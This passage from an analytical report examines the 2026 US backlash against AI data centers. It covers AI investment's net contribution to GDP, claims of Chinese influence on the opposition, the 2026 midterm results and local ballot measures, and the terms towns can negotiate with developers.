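Imports reduce the contribution further. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $700 million on servers made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $700 million, so GDP rises by $300 million. Statisticians subtract the servers because they were already counted in investment, not because imports shrink the economy.

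Three Federal Reserve economists estimate AI's contribution on this basis in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). They add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. The table uses their results, in percentage points of annualized growth, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

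| Quarter | AI investment before imports | Reduction for imports | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The economy grew by 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so AI accounted for about a third of that growth. Its contribution was a fifth as large one quarter earlier, so any single quarter is a poor guide. The categories also include electrical equipment for factories and software unrelated to AI.

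Estimates for 2025 vary just as much. Gioino cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which attributed 39% of growth in the first three quarters to information-processing equipment. That would be about 1 percentage point. Oliver Allen, an analyst at Pantheon, told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 percentage points of 2.5% growth in the same period. Differences in the treatment of imports and the definition of AI spending probably explain much of the gap.

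The latest figures are less favorable to Trump's argument. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). After revisions in November, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculated that imports of computers and semiconductors roughly cancelled out the contribution of investment in computers and software. That calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power plants, which is mostly domestic work.

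The official statistics may also leave out some of the gain. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has other companies make them abroad. Juniewicz and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that the statistics leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and have therefore understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

Some AI investment, however, displaces other investment. Baker notes that spending on structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and argues that AI is taking workers and materials from other projects. Rainey reports that residential investment fell by 3.3% in the third quarter and blames data centers for squeezing out home building. High interest rates could also explain part of that fall. But Baker also says AI-driven stock market gains have supported consumer spending, an effect the investment figures don't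 include.

The Golden Goose is therefore real, but a host town may get little of the wealth. Equipment makes up most of a data center's initial cost, and much of that money goes to Taiwan, or to Mexico, where factories assemble computers mostly with Taiwanese chips, according to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*. The profits go to shareholders, and Nvidia's engineers don't live in host areas such as rural Louisiana. The town gets construction work for a few years, a small permanent staff and whatever taxes it hasn't waived. A project could add billions of dollars to GDP and still leave its neighbors slightly worse off if their electricity bills rose by more than their taxes fell.

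### Would China gain from slower construction?

The United States has a large lead in AI spending. TS Lombard, an economic research firm, predicted that it would account for more than 80% of the $800 billion spent worldwide on AI infrastructure in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). That would leave less than $160 billion for China and every other country combined.

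The United States also had a large lead in computing power at the last detailed count. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their worldwide dataset and China had about 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI computing, and the shares may have changed since then.

American companies also design the leading AI chips. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, though it has loosened the rules at times. China is expanding its own chip industry in response to the restrictions.

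China's advantage is electricity. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States and adds several times as much generating capacity each year, although much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which don't produce power all the time.

These differences are the best support for Trump's argument. America is stronger in chips and China in power, so American companies could waste their advantage if they have nowhere to plug the chips in. Local refusals of data centers, power plants and transmission lines would make that more likely. Delays matter because the technology is moving so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a company that opened its largest site a year late could have less than a third of the computing power of a rival that kept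 pace. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put the argument more bluntly in November, saying that China's best way to win the race would be to convince Americans to stop developing AI.

But the American lead is too large for a few hundred refusals to decide the race. If opponents stopped 25% of this year's American spending, the United States would still spend about $480 billion, three times as much as the rest of the world. They have stopped far less, since the projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter were about one in twenty of those in development. Most refused projects are also much smaller than the campuses where companies train their most advanced models. A company that can't build such a campus in the United States could build it in an allied country and still use it for American AI.

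Comparing spending in dollars somewhat exaggerates the American lead, since construction is cheaper in China. Still, China has been making progress while the United States has been building data centers at record speed. Radcliffe reports that most analysts see the United States as the leader in advanced AI but that the gap may be narrowing, as Chinese companies release competitive models and a growing share of top researchers work in China. More American data centers would not directly change either trend. Changing the rules on chip exports would probably affect the balance more than hundreds of zoning votes would.

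A town can therefore refuse a data center without noticeably helping China. Long halts in several large states would matter more, especially if they stopped the biggest campuses or the power plants those campuses need. The damage would still depend on how many projects could move to other states.

### Is China behind the opposition?

Some supporters of data centers go further than Trump and say that China is stirring up the protests. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that any place trying to build data centers "is getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". On Fox News, O'Leary called opponents of his Utah project proxies for the Chinese government, and the network later apologized for airing the claim, according to TechSpot. Gizmodo reports that two Utah groups have sued O'Leary for defamation. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers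 to brief lawmakers on alleged propaganda by China, Russia and Iran. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that estimate covers opposition of every kind and doesn't measure foreign influence.

Many people who promote the theory that China is fueling opposition to data centers have money in AI, as WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* points out. Their financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), AI groups admitted that they could not say exactly how many posts against data centers came from China or its proxies. Their examples included posts from accounts based in South Asia and Africa. A foreign location doesn't show that China is involved, and people in other countries can dislike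 AI for their own reasons.

The best evidence of a Chinese operation is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The operators asked in Chinese for English comments written as if by Americans. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, and fake accounts then posted the strips on X with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. This finding is fairly credible because OpenAI depends on data centers and so had little reason to play down the campaign's reach.

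X made a larger claim on 27 August, four days before Trump's post. It said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

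OpenAI lists the same hashtag among those in its banned users' material, so the two companies may have found the same small campaign. If they did, their reports are not independent evidence of a wider one. The dates don't fit the theory well either, because the growth in opposition that Annenberg measured came between late winter and summer, after the posts Linvill found.

The story has been exaggerated in later accounts. On Cruz's podcast in November, the host Ben Ferguson said that "hundreds of thousands of bots" had been spreading misinformation about data centers. X described a network of roughly that size but connected only a small fraction of it to data centers.

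There are still reasons to take Chinese interference seriously. AEI, a conservative think tank, treats OpenAI's report as proof that China has "put its thumb" on the American debate. OpenAI compares the campaign with earlier Chinese operations against Western mining companies that threatened China's dominance in rare earths, so trying to damage a strategic American industry would fit a pattern. Investigators may also catch mostly clumsy operations and miss better ones. That possibility is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that hidden campaigns have changed public opinion.

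The operators' posts blamed data centers for rising capacity prices, and PJM's market monitor had already reached much the same conclusion. Americans have been running influence campaigns too. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

Abbott rejected the theory in a Fox News interview on 28 August, the day after X's announcement. He said he had halted projects in Texas after listening to constituents and "seeing the real problems they're facing in their communities", and that "none of that has anything to do with China". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in repeating his words, quotes them from a Business Insider report in *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (2026).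 Abbott was running for reelection, which gave him a reason to side with voters. But he had also been one of the industry's main supporters, and his explanation fits what opponents tell pollsters. Five days earlier, in an interview covered in Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026), he had blamed the speed of construction and developers who moved into communities without first winning support.

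## How did the parties respond, and what did voters decide?

Few Republican candidates wanted to defend Trump's post, because many had spent August distancing themselves from data centers. On 3 November, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. The post probably explains little of either result, since opposition was rising before Trump wrote it and voters cared more about prices.

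### The Republicans' bind

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio recruited data centers while he was the state's lieutenant governor, before taking over JD Vance's Senate seat in January 2025. His Democratic challenger, former senator Sherrod Brown, spent millions of dollars on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers". A Fox News poll in mid-August showed Brown 8 points ahead.

On 19 August, Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) revealed a memo about the race from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It told AI companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", and warned that a defeat for Husted would make politicians across the country wary of them. The Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026),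 a reprint from The New York Times, describes the memo as a plea for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign, so the committee had a reason to make the problem sound as bad as possible. One Republican operative told Axios that the committee should spend the money it had already raised from technology companies.

Husted ran no ads on the subject. He introduced a bill to protect customers from higher electricity rates. He denied that he had changed his mind, pointing out that he had always wanted data centers to pay local property taxes.

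In Wisconsin, Representative Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, had called data centers "exciting new technology" a few months earlier, but by August he wanted to repeal their tax incentives. His television ad called his Democratic opponent, the Milwaukee County executive, "Data Center David Crowley" and used a clip of him praising the industry. Crowley replied on his website that communities "shouldn't be forced to have a data center", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Both candidates were now campaigning against data centers, but neither wanted a moratorium.

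Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had made a similar turn. In 2025 he boasted that a $40 billion investment by Google made Texas "the epicenter of AI development", but on 3 August he halted projects waiting to connect to the grid. He also promised to ask the legislature to end the state's tax break for data centers, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026). His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause "could be for one day" and accused him of taking millions from data center executives, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Abbott issued the order 16 days before the Ohio memo, so the memo cannot have prompted it, but Northeastern University notes that he publicized the order again as other Republicans hardened their positions after the memo.

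Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium on data centers. Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's House seat after promising to "stop data centers". The party's leaders in Washington were less comfortable with these positions. House Speaker Mike Johnson, campaigning in Michigan with Representative Tom Barrett, warned that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect". The next day Barrett began airing an ad about standing up to his own party over tax money for data centers.

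An NPR analysis republished by MPR News, *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), found that ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate cost more than $45 million between January and August. Republicans benefited from about $22 million and Democrats from about $21 million. The similar totals exaggerate how far Republicans had turned against the industry, because more than half of the Republican total was spent in Georgia. Much of the advertising there attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the primary for governor to another Republican. Democrats ran almost twice as many different ads, in more states.

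Some Democrats had also supported data centers, which left them open to attack. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said in 2025 that he was proud of Amazon's $20 billion investment in data centers there. On 18 August 2026 he signed an order imposing what he called the country's strictest guardrails, and then aired an ad calling his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, the "number one fan of data centers". Garrity was already attacking him for welcoming developers. A week later the campaign group Climate Power advised Democratic campaigns and possible presidential candidates on how to use the issue, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026).

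### Answers to the post

Rogers now wanted to pause data centers, which by Trump's account were the only thing that would keep Michigan from being backwards and poor. NOTUS's *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* reports that the post undermined many Republicans who had pledged to pause new projects. The post followed disputes over beef and tariffs, and some Republicans feared that Trump's economic positions together would make them lose Congress.

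Republicans preferred to accept data centers with conditions. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular position was to accept them "as long as they pay for their own energy". On the day of the post, Vance gave Republicans a version of Trump's message that they could defend, but it relied on companies building power plants, a condition Trump had left out.

Trump's followers responded with "rare frustration and confusion", according to Axios. Commenters on a post are a poor sample of a party, but polls give a similar impression. In August, before the post, a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 adults found that 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities, its researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

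Democrats used the post to portray AI as a project that billionaires were forcing on ordinary people. One exception was Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who sided with Trump the same day and also cited competition with China, according to The Inquirer (2026). In a poll published the week before, however, six in ten likely voters in his state opposed building data centers for AI.

### Gavin Baker's case

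Gavin Baker published six arguments on X that defended data centers more carefully than Trump had. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, helped spread them. Nvidia sells the chips that data centers use, so Huang had an interest in spreading the arguments.

Baker addressed neighbors' fears about water and power. He wanted governments to require water-saving cooling systems in new projects, and he counted on large-load tariffs and similar agreements to make data centers pay for the power they need. These are reasonable answers, though neither prevents higher prices in PJM's capacity auctions.

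Baker argued that property-tax revenue can outweigh the sales-tax exemptions, though often one government collects the property tax and another loses the sales tax. He cited Quincy, Washington, as a town that data centers have transformed, but few places have gained as much.

He argued that construction creates demand for electricians, plumbers, welders and other skilled workers. The evidence for this is strong for the trades as a whole, but less so for a host town. Levy reports that union members often come to council meetings and answer residents' complaints, which executives rarely do.

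The environmental argument is the weakest. Baker expects natural gas, renewables and batteries to meet demand for now, and data centers to move toward solar power and storage later. That move is a prediction, but companies are already building the gas plants, in what Levy calls the biggest such construction boom ever.

Trump told opponents that they had no good reason to object. Baker named conditions that would make their objections much weaker, and a town could write several of those conditions into a permit or contract.

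### What the industry spent

Build American AI, the advocacy group with $50 million to spend on defending data centers, announced its campaign on the day of the post and planned to expand it as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. The group was also setting up a political fund, Building the Future, to support candidates, but for now it was focusing on issues rather than particular races, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

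The $50 million was a budget, and the group may have spent much less before the election. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, singles out its spending in Ohio and cites an analysis by the climate news site DeSmog that found at least $2.54 million in television advertising. The industry did badly in Ohio, but the campaign had only two months to change people's minds, which may have been too short for a fair test.

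Build American AI is linked to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wants light regulation of AI and a single national law that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows where they spent the most.

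| Network | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores, Democratic primary for a New York House seat | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Public First | For Bores, same primary | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million | Graham lost |

Leading the Future could claim some success in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates who would probably have won their safe seats anyway. It had started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

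Large donations from the AI industry may have hurt the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as Trump's puppet, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The donations made that attack easier. But Republicans also lost many races that year in which the industry had spent nothing, so Graham's defeat doesn't show that the donations were the cause.

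Super PAC spending is also a poor measure of whether anyone can persuade people to accept data centers, because the two networks were fighting mainly over how to regulate AI. Most voters would not have connected that issue with a building site in their county. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The recall in Missouri

On 1 September, the day after Trump's post, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed John Perkins from the city council because he had supported a data center. About 68% voted to recall him. Perkins was years away from his next election and became one of the first American officials to lose office over a data center deal, according to Tech Brew.

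Tech Brew says that he had backed a tax break of more than $6 billion. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* gives $6 billion as the size of the whole development. The project would still have amounted to about $500,000 for each of the city's 12,000 residents.

Residents had organized the recall well before Trump wrote the post, though the timing made it look like a reply to him. They had also been active in the August primaries, when a Republican who criticized how officials had communicated about the project won a county nomination. Officials elsewhere also faced recalls, and The Philadelphia Inquirer counted more than a dozen cities and towns where angry residents took some action before November.

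### The 41 local votes

On 3 November, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election reference site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
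|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
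| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezoning or permission for particular land | 5 | Nevada, Ohio | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The exception is the last row, where voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centers and some other developments. The result was good for the industry, but voters were not deciding whether to build anything.

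Many of the bans apply only to large data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A typical large project now in planning would be far over that limit, but a small facility for local businesses could still open. Trapnell lists five other Ohio towns with outright bans, while Bonatesta counts only three full bans in the state, probably because Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

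Other towns left the decision to their voters. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require one for any project on its former General Motors site that costs more than $450 million. Voters there chose this requirement over leaving the decision to the council, even though the developer had promised thousands of construction jobs.

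Opponents of data centers won 77% of the 265,967 votes cast, according to *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). Ruddock reports that measures in the Ohio communities of Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton passed with more than 70%. Many Republicans must have voted for limits, since one party's voters alone would struggle to produce such margins in small-town Ohio.

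But these places were not typical of the country. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and the campaign group Conserve Ohio had helped draft many of the measures there. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that residents, not officials, started more than half of the measures nationwide. A citizens' initiative usually reaches the ballot only where enough people are already angry enough to collect signatures. Towns content with a data center had little reason to hold a vote. The people who voted on these measures made up far less than 1% of the national electorate.

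Nine of the measures were also only advisory. Mahoney overstates the results by writing that voters in every place but Harwood banned data centers or halted all planned ones. At least one of the 41 measures counted, in Kansas, was not directly about data centers; Talking Points Memo describes it as a ban on a type of battery storage.

### Why the counts differ

Reports of the results give between 33 and 47 measures in ten or thirteen states. The figures differ mostly because people counted at different times and included different measures.

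*Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026), reprinted from the news service Stateline, reports that 33 measures had passed or were leading late on election night, with about a dozen still to report. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the next afternoon, says that data center opponents lost two of 41. Bonatesta's figure of one loss, published two days later, is more reliable because it accounts for every measure by type.

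Slade and colleagues count 47 measures, which equals the 41 in November plus six that Bonatesta says were voted on earlier in the year. Opponents of data centers won all six, bringing their total for the year to 46 of 47. Slade and colleagues give that result in one place and 44 of 47 in another, perhaps because some counts were unfinished. They also call all 47 measures moratoria, although only three of the November measures were.

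Bonatesta's list covers ten states: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ruddock's figure of thirteen may include states that voted earlier or planned to vote in December, when Clarksville, Arkansas, had two measures scheduled and Mandan, North Dakota, had one. Hatfield's figure of at least 38 is a count of jurisdictions, and one town can hold several votes, as Wilmington, Ohio, did with four.

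### The races for office

Brown defeated Husted in Ohio, as the Republican committee had feared. Data centers were central to Brown's campaign, and 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University supported a temporary ban on building them. But Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), so Husted might have lost even without any contact with data center developers.

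In Texas, Hinojosa beat Abbott, and James Talarico, a Democrat who wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, won the Senate race. Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat since 1986 to be elected state agriculture commissioner. He told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers everywhere were worried about water. His explanation is plausible, since the office deals with farming, though winning candidates are not neutral judges of why they won.

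Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on data center construction. Democrats also won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates the state's utilities, giving them control for the first time since 1996. This was the statewide contest most closely connected to data centers, because the commissioners help decide how much of the cost of new power plants households pay. Democrats had already won two seats in 2025, at least nine months before Trump's post.

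In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who supported state and federal moratoria, defeated Rogers, who supported a one-year moratorium. Voters who wanted a pause could have chosen either candidate. Abbott also lost, despite his pause. Voters may not have believed Republicans who changed their position so late, or may have voted mainly on other things.

Newsweek's evidence that the issue hurt Republicans is weaker than it looks. The magazine rated every member of Congress on AI policy and classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published as AI "boosters". It also says that 60% of the defeated Republican senators were boosters, but its count is two of five, which is 40%. More importantly, Newsweek does not report what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. Republicans in Congress favored data centers on average, so many of those defeated would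 probably be supporters of the industry whether or not the issue hurt them.

### How much did data centers matter to voters?

In October, an NBC News poll found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both results can be true. The October question allowed only one answer, so a voter worried about electricity prices would probably have named the cost of living. The exit poll let voters call any number of issues a major factor, and asking about data centers by name would have reminded them of the subject.

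CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because American television networks have often shared an exit poll. CBS found that large majorities opposed building a data center in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats.

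That last finding does not show that data centers won Democrats those votes. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if nobody had changed their vote over the issue. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data center, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates.

Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in Hart Research's exit poll for Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power had been urging Democrats to campaign on the issue, so it had an interest in the result. A lead on an issue also may not change many votes if few people choose a candidate because of that issue.

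The advertising is another reason for doubt. By the end of the campaign, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television ads had mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Yet shortly before the election, operatives in both parties told the New York Post that such messages were performing poorly. Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads did worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that the message stopped helping Democrats once Republicans adopted it too. Democrats may also have used it most in difficult races, where they would have done worse whatever their ads were about.

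Prices were probably the main link between data centers and the election results. Democrats made affordability their central theme, and data centers gave them a visible cause for rising electricity bills. The two issues are therefore hard to separate. A voter angry about a power bill could tell one pollster that prices mattered most and another that data centers were a major factor.

### Did the post change anything?

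Any effect of the post on public opinion is too small to see in the polls. In the best comparison, between Rasmussen's July and November polls, opposition to local data centers rose five points, or about one point a month. It had risen by more than two points a month between Annenberg's two earlier surveys. The pollsters asked different people different questions, so this does not prove that the rise slowed, but there is no sign that it sped up after the post.

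Better evidence would be a poll that asked similar people the same question a few days before and after 31 August, or an experiment that showed the post to only some voters. Without either, the five-point rise could be due to the post, two more months of campaign ads, higher electricity bills or chance.

The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to their defeat. Their survey took place in August, so it supports a link between the backlash and the election but doesn't show that the post added to the backlash. Reason goes further, concluding that voters punished Trump and his party for his support of data centers, but concedes that it would be "silly" to credit the Democrats' large margins to a single issue. Trump was unpopular on many subjects, and voters were also concerned about corruption and immigration enforcement.

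The post more plausibly affected Republican candidates. They had been trying to persuade voters that they would restrain data centers, and their party's leader called people who wanted that backwards. Axios warned at the time that Trump could ruin their "escape route". Some voters may have concluded that a Republican senator would follow Trump regardless of campaign promises. But Trump had been praising data centers in much the same terms all summer, and Democrats could have tied their opponents to him without the post.

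## Can a town make a data center pay, as Trump later urged?

In October, Trump began telling companies to pay the communities where they build, and after the elections he told communities to demand the money. Some towns have the leverage to do that. A town has more leverage if the company needs its consent and has few other sites, but the town also needs a contract it can enforce.

### From "backwards and poor" to "make them pay you"

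Trump met technology leaders at the White House on 29 September. They signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews of AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Speaking afterwards about data centers, Trump said companies would "make the community happy" and that people in host areas "have become very rich" while their taxes fell, as Raw Story's *Trump's baffling prediction immediately blows up in his face* (2026) reports. This was close to his August message, except that companies now had to do something to win people over.

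On 20 October Trump told reporters that residents or local teachers could receive a payout, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). The next day he wrote on Truth Social that companies that want their data centers to be popular should pay a "dividend" to the community, to individuals in it, or to both. He said he had seen very unpopular projects become "extremely popular" after a financial deal. Almazora (2026), in *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a ‘dividend’ for support*, notes that he did not say how large the dividend should be, who would fund it or how it would be distributed. In a separate post Trump claimed to have "mandated" that large new data centers make their own electricity, but his electricity pledge is voluntary.

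In an interview with Fox 2 Detroit on 26 October, Trump said a Louisiana community had opposed a data center until every resident got a $10,000 check, "and everybody loved it". The New Orleans station WWL-TV found no evidence of these checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump claim shredded as demonstrably false by local TV station* (2026). Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that brokers large data center projects, knew of no direct payments to residents. Its spokesperson said that if there were any, "I'd be shouting it from the rooftops". Two opponents who live beside Meta's Hyperion campus had received nothing.

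The spokesperson guessed that Trump was thinking of bonuses of up to $50,000 for public school teachers in Richland Parish, where Meta is building Hyperion. The parish pays them out of a surge in sales tax revenue during construction. Trump may also have confused Louisiana with Pennsylvania, where a developer has offered $10,000 to each household in one township but has not paid it. In the same interview, he correctly said that taxes are falling in some host communities. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, cut its tax rates after construction of a Hut 8 data center raised its sales tax revenue by 10%. Both parishes rely on construction spending, which will drop when the buildings are finished.

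At a news conference on 20 November, after discussing the companies, Trump told towns, "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off," according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026).

This advice contradicts the August post. If a payment can turn opponents into supporters, they had a reason to object other than wanting to be poor, and whether a data center benefits a town depends partly on the deal. But Trump still did not allow for a town deciding that no deal is good enough. That weakens his advice, because a company has little reason to pay for a town's approval if it knows the town will never refuse.

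### The threatened tax on data centers abroad

Trump also said on 20 November that the United States would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries, then said that they could but would face a "tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he mentioned a proposed data center in Finland and called the plan a "breaking story" that he had not yet told his officials about.

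Trump argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, links this to reports that Chinese companies train AI models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia to get around American restrictions on chip exports. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on overseas AI facilities a few days earlier, but a tax would apply much more broadly. Google committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure in Finland in September, and Amazon plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, partly in data centers. Many such sites run ordinary cloud services alongside AI, and Trump did not say whether the tax would cover them.

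Neither the dividend nor the tax appears to have become policy by early December. The dividend was only advice to companies. The law Trump signed on 3 December requires developers to help pay for the grid, but not to pay residents. A new tax would normally require an act of Congress, which Democrats will control from January.

Even if Congress passed the tax, it would do little to strengthen a town's bargaining position, because the town competes mainly with other American towns. Trump said at the same news conference that companies unwilling to build in Texas or California would go to West Virginia, and that many places "want them badly". A company can pay a town less when more places want its data center.

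### What a town can ask for

A town can bargain when a company needs something the town controls, such as rezoning, annexation, a water connection or a tax abatement. The two sides usually write their terms into a development agreement or a community benefits agreement.

The largest sum is often a payment in lieu of taxes, a fixed amount that the company pays instead of ordinary property tax. It can give the town a steadier income. In the invented town with a 1% tax rate, a $1 billion data center would pay $10 million in its first year but only $4.4 million once its equipment had lost 80% of its value. A flat payment of $7 million a year would bring in less at first and more later. But a fixed payment can hide a large tax cut, so residents need to know what the company would otherwise owe.

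A company can also pay into a community fund for things like parks, fire engines or checks to households. Goetzel and colleagues propose a more ambitious version called a community equity endowment. The developer and outside investors would put some of their shares in the project into a fund, and residents would receive part of any profits. Residents would gain more from a very successful project than from a fixed payment, but they would get nothing from a failed one. A town that has to repair its roads whether or not the project succeeds may prefer the fixed payment.

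Water and noise guarantees work best as numerical limits, such as gallons per day or decibels at the property line. These are easier to enforce than a promise to be a good neighbor, provided the town and the company also agree on who takes the measurements. Electricity rates are harder for a town to control because state regulators set them, but the town can still make its approval conditional on the company signing a contract with the utility that protects other customers.

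Hiring terms can reserve a share of jobs for local people or require the company to fund training. In Racine, Wisconsin, Microsoft and a technical college opened a data center academy that is meant to train more than 1,000 students in five years. A town should compare the number of trainees with the number of permanent jobs nearby, because a campus may need only a few hundred people.

A town can give a company more reason to keep its promises of jobs or investment by attaching penalties. It can approve a project in phases and withhold approval of the next phase if the company misses a milestone, or it can require the company to repay its tax breaks. It can also have a third party hold money in escrow until the company meets a condition. The town can also require a decommissioning bond, which is an insurer's or bank's guarantee to pay for clearing the site if the owner does not. A Brookings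 symposium listed several of these tools as needing more research, so towns have little evidence on which ones work best.

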